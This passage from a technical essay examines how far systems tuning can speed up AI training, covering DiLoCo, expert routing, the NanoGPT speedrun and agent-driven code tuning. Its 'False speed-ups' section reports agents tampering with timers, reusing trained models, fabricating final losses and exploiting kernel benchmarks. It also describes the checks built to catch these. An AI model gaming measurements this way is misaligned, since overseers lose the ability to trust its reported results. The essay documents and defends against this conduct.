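The original DiLoCo lowers average traffic, but the groups still send the whole model at once and wait for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a version that sends different parts of the model at different times, keeps training while they are in transit and compresses the updates to 4 bits per weight. *AutoLoCo* (2026) describes one that varies the number of steps between exchanges during the run.

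Longer delays in applying updates harm the model, because each group keeps training from outdated weights. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) reports a loss of 2.71 when an exchange overlapped with a whole round of local training, compared with 2.67 without overlap. Streaming DiLoCo's developers recommend an overlap of at most five steps. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), this raises the share of time spent computing from 85 to 95 per cent on a link of 10 gigabits a second, but leaves it at 36 per cent on a link of 0.1 gigabits a second.

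When groups wait for one another, a device failure in one also stops the others. A team at Google let the other groups keep training in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each group sends parts of its model to a central program, which makes an update once enough groups have sent theirs. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A failed group rejoins later with the current model weights.

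The team simulated how much of a cluster's time would go to useful work if each chip failed once a year on average:

| Simulated chips | Ordinary training, every failure stops the run | Ordinary training, continuing without the failed part | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

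Compared with the second method, Decoupled DiLoCo does 1.1 times as much useful work on 150,000 chips and 1.5 times as much on 1.2 million. These figures assume a failure rate about three times the rate of interruptions in the Beam run, so the gain in practice could be smaller. The real experiments used thousands of chips, and the resulting models performed about as well as those trained with ordinary data parallelism. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents the method as a way to train across distant data centres.

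DiLoCo helps much less in a run inside one well-connected building, where developers can already overlap most of the gradient exchange with computation. Each group still needs fast links for its own tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism.

### Designing the model around the network

DeepSeek-V3 splits each layer's 256 experts across eight servers and limits each token to four of those servers. It adds up the token's two highest expert scores on each server, keeps the four servers with the highest totals, and picks the eight highest-scoring experts on them. If a token's eight best experts are spread across six servers, the token has to use lower-scoring experts in place of some of them.

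Sending each token only once per server saves time even without changing the model. Zhao and colleagues write *t* for the time it takes to send one copy across the network, so sending eight copies takes 8*t*. Eight experts picked at random would be spread across 5.3 servers on average, which reduces the time to 5.3*t*. The four-server limit reduces it further, to at most 4*t*.

Computation and communication took about equally long in DeepSeek's run. Without the limit, communication would have taken about 1.3 times as long as computation, so the limit made these layers up to 1.3 times as fast, if the two overlapped perfectly. The engineers say they tested the routing on smaller models first, but the accuracy loss they report is for 8-bit training, not the routing.

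A stricter limit would save more communication but leave each token with fewer experts to choose from. If each token were limited to one server, it could choose from only 32. The model would also keep a limit like this when moved to hardware where it saves little, such as one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which has room for all of DeepSeek-V3's experts.

Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers to remove several of the obstacles they had to work around:

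- Their chips rounded too coarsely when adding up 8-bit products, so they ask for more precise addition.
- They want the matrix units to apply scaling factors directly, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips now do.
- A separate processor should handle communication. Freeing the GPU processing units that DeepSeek reserved for it would provide up to 18 per cent more computing power, though a run limited by its network would gain less.
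- Chips should compress data in hardware. DeepSeek's engineers developed an 8-bit format that preserved accuracy better than the standard ones, but didn't use it because conversion could add 50 to 100 per cent to the time of an exchange.

They also ask for better detection of hardware errors that silently corrupt a model.

### Does this count as systems tuning?

The InfraRSI Team's contract would exclude DiLoCo because it changes the optimiser updates, and the four-server limit because it changes the architecture. It could permit smaller number formats.

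One could reasonably use a broader definition, because developers make these changes to use their hardware better and care about how soon they get a model of a given quality. The InfraRSI Team's own test accepts a loss up to 3 per cent higher than the original's. DeepSeek's 8-bit training and Nvidia's 4-bit training are within that margin. In the scaling study, DiLoCo with up to eight groups was also within it for every model of at least 180 million weights.

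If changing number formats counts as tuning, the maximum speedup for a run like Llama's rises from 1.8-fold to about 3.1-fold with 8-bit numbers, and to about 5-fold with 4-bit numbers and the GB200's ratio of speeds. These figures assume that 15 per cent of the matrix multiplication stays in 16 bits and that engineers remove all other losses except the slower clock.

One reason to prefer the narrower definition is that changes within it are easier to test. Engineers can check a new layout by running a few steps and seeing whether the results match the old layout's, apart from rounding. Changes to the procedure can take much longer to judge. Nvidia's faster gradient exchange, for example, led to instability 8 trillion tokens into the run. The InfraRSI Team's test also accepts 3 per cent of extra loss. At the rate in Nvidia's comparison of 4-bit formats, making up that difference would take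 more than twice as much text.

A broader definition also makes it hard to say where systems tuning ends. Charles and colleagues write that DiLoCo "fundamentally alters training dynamics", and it improves the model even with one group, when it saves no communication. Mixture-of-experts designs raise the same problem on a larger scale. Training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, and its developers claim comparable or better performance. If that tenfold saving counted as systems tuning, peak hardware speed would no longer cap the gains.

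The narrower definition is therefore more useful for estimating a limit. Number formats are a partial exception, because each chip supports only a few and their peak speeds are known, so a separate limit can be calculated for each format.

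## How much past progress came from better use of hardware?

Training gets faster when a model needs less arithmetic or when chips do the arithmetic faster, and most records of past progress mix the two. They can be roughly separated in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, where nearly all of the gains came from needing less arithmetic. Better hardware use accounts for a larger share in estimates that start in 2019, but the size of that share varies between estimates.

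### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the speedrun train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest program holds the record. The contest started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes to train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with 124 million weights. The rules fix the hardware and the target loss but leave the architecture, the optimiser and the systems software open (METR, 2026). Because the training procedure is not fixed, a new record can come from doing less arithmetic, doing it faster, or both.

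The record time fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed there until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. It then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, four of them with help from AI agents, and the time was 1.43 minutes, 31 times as fast as at the start. Five more records by April raised the speedup to 33 times.

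METR used an AI coding assistant to sort the 77 records by the part of the software they changed. Most early records changed the model's architecture. Contestants then worked more on attention and on dividing work among the GPUs, and later turned to the optimiser and to kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip. METR also sorted the records by where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it another 3.0 times faster, and new ideas another 1.6 times.

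A record that changes systems software can also reduce the amount of arithmetic. Record 12 gained 30 per cent by adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for running different patterns of attention efficiently. If the pattern limits attention to nearby tokens, the GPU does less arithmetic and does it faster. Sorting records by software layer therefore can't show how much of the gain came from better use of hardware.

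### Fewer FLOP or faster FLOP?

Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, tried to separate the two in 2026. He asked two AI systems, Claude and Codex, to estimate how many tokens and FLOP each record-holding program used, and compared the FLOP with the training time. FLOP and training time fell by nearly the same factor. Over the whole contest, using fewer FLOP made training about 28 times faster, and everything else made it only about 1.1 times faster.

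The AI systems could have misjudged some of the programs, but a simple calculation supports the main result. Karpathy's starting program trained on about 10 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 124 million × 10 billion, or 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At peak speed, eight H100s could do 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 45 minutes, so the program ran at about 35 per cent of peak. Perfect use of the hardware would have made it 2.9 times faster, or 5.7 times if every operation had also used 8-bit numbers. To reach a 31-fold speedup, contestants must have cut the arithmetic at least fivefold.

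The figure of 1.1 is a net change, so it can understate the contribution of systems work. For example, a new architecture might need half the arithmetic but add many small operations that leave the matrix units idle. Faster kernels may then only restore utilisation to its earlier level. Gundlach also notes that Karpathy's program was already highly optimised in 2024, with fast attention and combined operations, so contestants had less to gain from tuning.

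The gains have not obviously become harder to find. METR estimates that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, and that this changed little as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. It bases this on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI judge, and the effort estimates are very uncertain.

### What changed between 2019 and 2024

To estimate the effect of earlier tuning, Gundlach compared what it cost to train GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion weights, in 2019 and in 2024. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000 to $50,000, and Karpathy reproduced the model for $672. Gundlach then removed the effects of cheaper hardware and less arithmetic:

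- A dollar bought about 11 times as much peak arithmetic in 2024 as in 2019.
- Karpathy needed about a third as many FLOP, because he used better text and did not train on it repeatedly.
- Together, these would reduce $50,000 to about $1,515.
- That is still 2.25 times what Karpathy paid, so Gundlach attributes a factor of 2.25 to better use of hardware.

He warns that the prices and the number of times OpenAI repeated its text could each be wrong by a factor of four, so the remaining factor could be anything from negligible to reasonably large.

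Gundlach appears to overstate the H100's speed by using its listed 1,979 trillion FLOP a second, which is twice the peak for ordinary 16-bit training. With the ordinary peak, a dollar bought only about 5.5 times as much arithmetic, and the remaining factor doubles to 4.5. If OpenAI's run processed 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, utilisation would then have risen from roughly 10 per cent in 2019 to 43 per cent in 2024.

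FlashAttention made better use of the hardware by reducing the amount of data the GPU moved when computing attention. Many earlier methods reduced the arithmetic but ran no faster, because they ignored the time spent moving data. According to Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention-2* (2023), the first version reached only 25 to 40 per cent of the GPU's peak speed. The second was about twice as fast, and training GPT-style models with it on A100s reached up to 72 per cent of peak. Going from 72 per cent to perfect use of the hardware would make training only about 1.4 times faster.

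### Why another estimate is much higher

Parker Whitfill estimates that training GPT-2 has become 707 times faster on fixed hardware since 2019. METR says that his total includes gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, and puts Gundlach's figure at about 75. Whitfill and Gundlach both find that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to a factor of 27 to 41 over seven years. Whitfill's total therefore leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for everything other than the reduction in FLOP, or nearly half of the progress when counted in doublings.

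The totals of 707 and 75 measure different things. The 75 matches the fall in cost from $50,000 to $672, so it includes cheaper hardware and ends in 2024, before nearly all of the speedrun's gains. Without the cheaper hardware, a factor of 7 to 14 remains, depending on which peak speed is right for the H100. Multiplying that by the speedrun's factor of 31 gives roughly 210 to 420 for the whole period. The comparison is rough because the two parts use models of different sizes, but it removes most of the gap between the totals.

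Estimates of the gain from better hardware use still differ. Gundlach's figures for the two periods multiply to about 2.5, or 5 with the lower H100 peak, compared with 17 to 26 for Whitfill. Number formats may explain much of this difference. A recent GPU can run several times faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and Whitfill counts that as a gain. Gundlach's comparison doesn't include it, because the peak speed he uses for OpenAI's 2019 chips is already a 16-bit figure. Some of Whitfill's remaining factor could also come from better training text, which Gundlach's yearly rate leaves out.

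A newer result by Karpathy suggests a total well below 707 for the larger model. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), beat GPT-2 XL's score on 22 tests in January 2026 with a run that cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Part of this 600-fold fall in cost came from cheaper hardware. The original run used 32 TPUs for 168 hours and the new one used eight H100s for about three, so the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak speed fell about 94-fold. If utilisation rose fourfold, as the corrected 2024 comparison suggests, the necessary FLOP fell about 24-fold, or 1.6-fold a year, which agrees with both researchers' rate.

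A fourfold gain since 2019 therefore seems a reasonable estimate if number formats stay the same. Starting the comparison from 32-bit training on a GPU would give a larger gain.

The same ambiguity affects estimates for larger models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Steven Byrnes originally estimated that systems work had given a gain of up to 20-fold. A commenter replied that the gain was closer to twofold, because large runs have had similar MFU for years. Published figures support the commenter's point about MFU, which was only slightly higher for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 than for Narayanan and colleagues' GPT-3 design in 2021. But switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers can make training much faster without raising MFU, because it also raises the hardware's peak speed, against which MFU is measured.

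Keeping utilisation constant can also take a lot of work. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that engineers have to keep improving their software just to keep faster chips and larger clusters busy. Reversing the fall in utilisation that Fernandez and colleagues measured between A100s and H100s would have required software almost 1.5 times as fast, yet a chart of MFU over time would show no progress. Byrnes still thinks this kind of optimisation always has a ceiling.

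### Algorithmic progress at larger scales

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually measure how much less arithmetic a newer method needs to match an older one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 90 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold reduction in compute each year.

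Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this progress experimentally. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers, gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate effects would have predicted 21.7-fold, so combining individually measured gains can greatly overstate progress. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold.

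The team then trained models of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Reduction in FLOP |
|---|---|
| from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6-fold |
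| total, before rounding | 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year |

The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the trend would change the total considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill's argument that Ho and colleagues' method overstates progress by about a factor of ten, because models with more compute also tended to be more efficient. That correction would reduce 22,000 to about 2,200, which is near the experimental estimate.

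*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates that developers can now match GPT-3 with about 170 times fewer FLOP than its original training took.

None of these figures includes faster execution of the same arithmetic. They also leave out a hardware advantage of the transformer. An LSTM has to process the tokens of a passage in order, while a transformer can process them together during training, which keeps a GPU much busier. Switching from LSTMs to transformers therefore probably cut training time by a larger factor than it cut FLOP.

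Even so, algorithmic progress has been much larger than the remaining room for tuning. Removing every loss except the slower clock could have sped up Llama's run about 1.8-fold. At 2.1-fold a year, algorithmic progress would speed up training by more than that in one year.

### Systems work that makes larger models possible

Developers invest heavily in better hardware use, even though it appears to have saved little. Gundlach argues that much of this work lets them train larger models but does little to reduce the cost of training models they could already train.

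The speedrun can't measure this benefit. Its starting model needs about 2 gigabytes for weights, gradients and optimiser state, so it fits easily on one H100, and fast links connect all eight GPUs inside a single server. Llama 3.1 405B needs over 3,000 times as much memory. Meta could not have trained it at all without some way to divide this data among GPUs or move it in and out of their memory, so there is no earlier training run against which to measure the improvement.

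The benefit also grows with scale where a comparison is possible. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that using tensor and pipeline parallelism instead of sharding alone made training a 175-billion-parameter model 1.07 times as fast on 384 GPUs and 3.2 times as fast on 1,536.

Systems work may also deserve some indirect credit for algorithmic progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, software that made larger runs possible increased what developers gained from the transformer. But larger runs also required more money and better chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and since utilisation barely changed, nearly all of that growth must have come from more devices, faster devices or longer runs. Because software, money and chips were all necessary, there is no unique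 way to divide the credit among them.

Gundlach's answer convincingly explains why developers value this work, and it means that the speedrun's factor of 1.1 understates how much systems engineering contributed to AI progress. But it does not raise the limit on speeding up a fixed training procedure. Once Meta could train Llama 3.1 405B, software that could handle a model ten times larger would not by itself have made that run finish sooner.

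## How well do AI systems tune training code?

AI agents can make poorly tuned training code several times faster, but on code that people have already optimised heavily they have gained only about 1 per cent. (An agent here is a language model with software that lets it edit files, run experiments and use the results to choose its next step.)

The InfraRSI Team ran the most relevant test, because its rules hold the training procedure fixed. Their agent can change launch settings, such as the number of passages a GPU processes at once, and rewrite parts of the training program.

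### How InfraRSI searches

Each trial occupies several GPUs, so a search can run only 10 to 20 trials. Before the search, the software runs the original program repeatedly to measure how much its speed varies by chance. The variation was as low as 0.04 per cent on dedicated servers but exceeded 6 per cent on some shared ones, where a single comparison could not reveal a real gain of 1 per cent.

The first three trials test very different setups: the best one from earlier work on similar hardware, the language model's top choice, and a random one. After that, the software fits two statistical models, one for speed and one for memory, to all the results so far and uses them to choose what to try next.

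InfraRSI can't rely on the language model alone, because the language model was bad at predicting speed. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements ranged from −0.49 to −0.06, where 1 means the predictions put the changes in the right order and −1 means they reverse it. In tests on training Google's Gemma 4 26B, the language model predicted that compiling the program would make training 2 per cent faster, but the measured gain was 55 per cent. In tests on another model, it expected extra communication channels to slow training slightly, but they made it 10 per cent faster. InfraRSI therefore tests some important settings that the language model rates poorly.

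The software also uses crashed trials to fit its memory model. A trial that finishes shows how much memory its setup needs, while one that runs out of memory shows only a minimum. For example, if a run on an 80-gigabyte GPU crashes when it is 6 gigabytes short, the setup needs at least 86 gigabytes. From both kinds of result, the software estimates how much memory each setting uses or saves, so it can pair a fast setting that uses a lot of memory with one that frees memory.

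On Gemma, InfraRSI made training 2.75 times as fast by combining several changes, two of which failed on their own. Turning off recomputation left the GPUs about 18 gigabytes short of memory, and compiling the program made it hang because of a conflict with Liger, a library of ready-made kernels. A search that changed one setting at a time would have rejected both. InfraRSI turned off part of Liger, which saved about 14 gigabytes and removed the conflict, then turned off recomputation, compiled the program and added new attention code.

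### What InfraRSI gained

The team compared InfraRSI with two other coding agents and a tool that changes only launch settings, all under the same contract:

| Model | GPUs | MFU before | MFU after | InfraRSI speed-up | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 H100s | 25.3% | 43.8% | 1.73 times | 1.62 times |
| Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts) | 8 H200s | 6.4% | 17.6% | 2.75 times | 1.33 times |
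| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 H200s | 29.3% | 45.4% | 1.55 times | 1.39 times |
| Qwen3.5-35B (mixture of experts) | 16 H100s | 8.7% | 13.2% | 1.51 times | 1.17 times |

InfraRSI's geometric mean speed-up was 1.83 times, compared with 1.23 to 1.37 times for the others. Mean model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) rose from 17.4 to 30.0 per cent.

The starting programs left a lot of room for improvement. On the two models without experts, InfraRSI ended at 44 to 45 per cent of the chips' peak speed, only slightly more than Meta reached with Llama 3.1 405B on thousands of GPUs. The mixture-of-experts models ended at 13 and 18 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3 trained at about 44 per cent of its chips' 16-bit peak, partly by using 8-bit arithmetic. Speeding up Llama's run 1.83 times would take it from 41 to 75 per cent of peak, just above the 74 per cent that the chip's slower clock allows.

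The clusters were also small. Three of the four runs used a single server, so their GPUs never had to communicate over the slow network between servers. None of the tests covered the long pipelines and frequent hardware failures that waste much of a large run's time.

For small runs like these, though, the search can quickly save more GPU time than it uses. In one test on Qwen3.5-9B, it took about 7 GPU-hours and made training 1.74 times as fast, which cuts GPU time by 43 per cent. At that rate, the search saves more GPU time than it uses on any run that would originally have taken more than about two hours on eight GPUs, although this leaves out the language model's fees. The strictness of the quality test made little difference. When the team changed the permitted difference in loss from 3 per cent to 0.1 or 50 per cent, the final speed-up stayed between 1.70 and 1.75 times.

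### Settings that help one chip and slow another

A change that speeds up training on one kind of GPU can slow it down on another. In the team's records, splitting each layer of Qwen3-8B between two GPUs made training 24 per cent faster on Nvidia's H20s but 4 per cent slower on H100s. The H20 has slightly faster memory than the H100 but does 16-bit arithmetic at only about 15 per cent of its speed, so sharing the arithmetic saved more time than the extra communication took. On the H100s, where the arithmetic was already fast, communication took more time than sharing saved. Using 8-bit numbers for attention also sped up training by 6 per cent on H20s but slowed it by 8 per cent on H200s.

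Results from earlier searches can still help a new one if the software picks them carefully. On Qwen3.5-9B, a search without earlier results reached a speed-up of 1.70 times. Adding all eligible results didn't improve this, but using only those from other types of GPU raised it to 1.82 times. The test covered one model, and the speed-up a search finds varies by chance, so this is weak evidence that the agent gets better with experience.

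### Faster kernels and Amdahl's law

A large gain on one kernel can have a small effect on a training run. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, its agent for improving programs, made an important matrix-multiplication kernel 23 per cent faster, which reduced the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent.

That kernel must have taken up about 5.3 per cent of the training time, because making it 1.23 times as fast cut its own time by 19 per cent but the total by only 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, training would have become only about 1.06 times as fast even if AlphaEvolve had cut the kernel's time to zero.

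A saving of 1 per cent can still be valuable. On a 68-day run using 16,384 GPUs, it is about 16 hours, or 270,000 GPU-hours. AlphaEvolve also cut the time engineers spent on a kernel from weeks to days, and made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5 per cent faster.

Gains can be much larger outside the biggest AI companies. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its models of forces between atoms roughly four times as fast to train and run. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

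### How close agents get to the hardware limit

Several benchmarks from 2026 compare agents' kernels with the fastest time the hardware could allow, because a speed-up alone doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. In *KernelShift* (2026), agents wrote kernels for Graviton3, an Amazon server processor. Experts' code from two popular libraries reached 7 to 8 per cent of the processor's theoretical limit. The best agents' kernels were two to three times as fast, but still reached less than a quarter of the limit. For a third library, the experts' code reached 43 per cent and was faster than every agent's.

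*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test from Nvidia, with 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. It scores kernels on B200 GPUs, using a scale where 0.5 is the baseline and 1 is the hardware limit. Nvidia's own agent had a median score of 0.73, better than the baseline but well short of the hardware limit. Only 46 of the problems involve a backward pass, so the benchmark is more relevant to running models than to training them. *CANN Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to Huawei's Ascend chips, which have fewer public examples for programmers to learn from.

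These limits apply only if the operation itself stays the same. They also leave out most of the delays in a large training run, so GPUs running perfect kernels could still spend much of their time waiting for data from other GPUs.

### Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up

The largest published gain comes from a test that Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the test, in which its language model Claude is given a program that trains a small AI model and must make the program run as fast as possible. Claude can rewrite the program, time it and try again, but the result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make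 it 4 times as fast.

This is strong evidence that the models have improved at the task, because the test stayed the same. The comparison with people covers at most one working day, so it doesn't show how fast an expert could make the program in several weeks.

The 52-fold figure is also a poor guide to how much faster a large training run could become. If Claude kept the amount of arithmetic the same, the original program can have used at most 1/52, or about 2 per cent, of the machine's peak speed. Llama 3.1 405B, by comparison, trained at 41 per cent of its hardware's peak speed. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that readers shouldn't treat it as a real-world training speed-up.

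The test also uses different hardware. It runs on a computer with ordinary processors, not GPUs, according to *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and has run similar tests itself. A program on one such computer doesn't have to divide a model among thousands of devices, which causes much of the difficulty in large runs.

Agents can also save time on large clusters by finding faults. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that made tens of thousands of training jobs crash. Claude found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two to three days. This is a single example that the company chose, but faults like this can delay a run more than a slow kernel does.

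### Starting from code that experts have tuned

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, ran a harder test in 2026. It gave agents a NanoGPT speedrun program that people had been improving for almost two years. The program trained the model in 85.56 seconds.

To compare agents with people, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR estimates that a person needs 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. If an agent has gained 1 per cent by the time it has spent $2,500 and then finds nothing more, its horizon is $2,500.

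Six models each worked on the program with 32 H100s, at a cost of up to $10,000 per run. METR then timed their solutions again. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no real improvement, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most runs' costs, and METR thinks its software used the GPUs inefficiently. A cheaper setup would reach the same gains sooner but probably wouldn't make them much larger. The horizon also depends on how much people are estimated to spend for each 1 per cent gain. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400.

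Very little of this gain came from systems tuning. GPT-5.5 noticed delays in the training logs and found a faster way to prepare text for the GPUs, which was worth about 0.4 per cent. The contest's maintainer liked this change best. Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from giving the last part of training a larger share of the steps, which changes the training procedure. The other improvements changed things like the learning schedule, the range of attention or which weights the optimiser updated. Under the InfraRSI Team's contract, GPT-5.5 would have gained less than half a per cent and Opus 4.8 almost nothing.

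Agents have also helped set four official speedrun records, three of which involved systems work. According to METR, one agent improved how the program divides training among GPUs, and two improved kernels. The fourth changed the training schedule and discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months. METR found none of the four especially deep, but many recent records by people weren't either. Each record credits a person, and the teams didn't report how many attempts failed, so it's hard to tell how much the agents did alone.

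### Searching for better training methods

Agents have done better on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time. Contestants can change the optimiser and its settings but not the model or the data, so to set a record they need a better training method but don't need to use the hardware more efficiently.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result needed 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the best human entry's 2,990. But the agents used many ideas that people had published during the contest, and they made no progress when the company required them to find new ones.

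Prime Intellect later tested 18 models without internet access. They started at 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap, while the next best model closed 54 per cent. The winning methods resembled published ones, and the better models stood out mainly by testing them more carefully, repeating borderline experiments and returning to old ideas after changing other parts of the method.

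The AI company Intology found much less progress in *NanoGPT-Bench*, where coding agents recovered only 9.3 per cent of the improvement people had made. The agents spent most of their computing time adjusting numerical settings and rarely tried new algorithms. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the difference doesn't show how quickly agents have improved. Prime Intellect also warns that methods from such a small contest may not work in larger training runs.

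### False speed-ups

An agent told to reduce a measured time can also lower it by interfering with the measurement. In early versions of its speedrun test, METR saw agents try to control the timer, use an already trained model, or make up the final loss. METR then moved the timer and the scoring into files the agents couldn't edit. The new version checks that the model is untrained when the clock starts, then calculates the loss directly from the model's predictions.

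Programs can exploit kernel tests in other ways. A GPU works in the background while the program keeps running, so the program can stop the timer before the GPU has finished. It can also save an answer from an earlier test and return it instead of recalculating it. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5 per cent of their agent's submissions for attempts to exploit the test. Their software runs each kernel in a separate process, clears the GPU's cache, fixes its clock speed and searches the code for known tricks.

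The InfraRSI Team used 16 checks, which they later applied to 1,212 stored trials:

| What the checks cover | Trials rejected |
|---|---|
| crashes, unfinished training and memory use | 352 |
| the model, the data, the amount of text per update and protected files | 7 |
| the number of optimiser updates | 0 |
| loss, gradients and number formats | 41 |
| whether two clocks agree and the gain appears again in a new test | 0 |

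The table counts each trial under the first group of checks it failed. Most of the 400 rejected trials had crashed or failed to finish, but 39 would have passed without the checks on loss and gradients.

Automatic checks still missed some false gains, such as those from postponing optimiser updates or using forbidden number formats. The team found these only by reviewing the source code, and this review could become a bottleneck if agents produce changes faster than people can check them.

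Even an honest agent can mistake random measurement error for a speedup. If it tries 650 equally fast versions of a program, and each measurement has a typical random error of 0.2 per cent, the luckiest version will appear about 0.6 per cent faster than the original. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions and the real gain was only about 1 per cent. Repeated measurements were therefore essential, and METR ran every claimed improvement at least 40 more times.

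Some changes pass all these tests but have little use elsewhere. Opus 4.8 gained about half a per cent by stopping training as soon as the loss reached the contest's target. The maintainer rejected the change because it was too closely fitted to that one target.

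## Can systems tuning alone drive recursive self-improvement?

Systems tuning alone can't keep AI progress accelerating, because the total speed-up it can give has a limit. The argument has four steps:

1. A training run takes C / (N × P × U), where C is the arithmetic it requires, N the number of devices, P the peak speed of each and U their utilisation.
2. A fixed training procedure fixes C, and fixed hardware fixes N and P, so tuning can change only U.
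3. U cannot exceed 1.
4. All rounds of tuning together can therefore make the run at most 1/U times as fast as it was at the start.

A run at 40 per cent of peak speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast, whether the gain comes in one round or a thousand and whether people or AI systems do the tuning. The training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and at fivefold, developers get another factor of 2.5 about every seven months anyway. For Llama 3.1 405B, the practical limit was a speedup of about 1.8-fold, which equals a little over four months of compute growth at that rate.

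*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) similarly notes that a kernel running at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as fast, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

### A feedback loop with a ceiling

Tuning could still speed up further tuning for a while. Better utilisation lets an agent run more trials on the same devices, and may also produce a better agent sooner. A simple equation describes this:

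dU/dt = k × Uᵃ × (1 − U/Umax)

The left side is the rate at which utilisation rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures the feedback. If a is 0, better utilisation doesn't help the tuning. If a is 1, doubling utilisation doubles the pace, which is roughly what to expect if the tuners' only constraint is GPU time. For a to be higher than 1, faster training must also produce better tuners. The last factor is the share of the ceiling not yet reached, and it falls to zero as U approaches Umax.

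Suppose a poorly tuned run starts at 10 per cent of peak and gains one percentage point in the first month. With a generous value of 2 for a, and the 74 per cent that an H100 can sustain as the ceiling, the equation gives:

| Utilisation | Points gained per month | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| 60% | 7.9 | 11.1 |
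| 70% | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| 73% | 0.8 | 14.6 |

The first doubling takes 5.3 months and the second only 3.5. Progress looks rapidly accelerating if you see only those nine months, but a third doubling is impossible because it would require reaching 80 per cent, and the ceiling is 74 per cent. Changing k or a affects how soon the run gets close to the ceiling, but doesn't raise or lower it.

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of a technology rises as the technology improves, without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. In this equation, that is true only while

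U < Umax × (a − 1) / a

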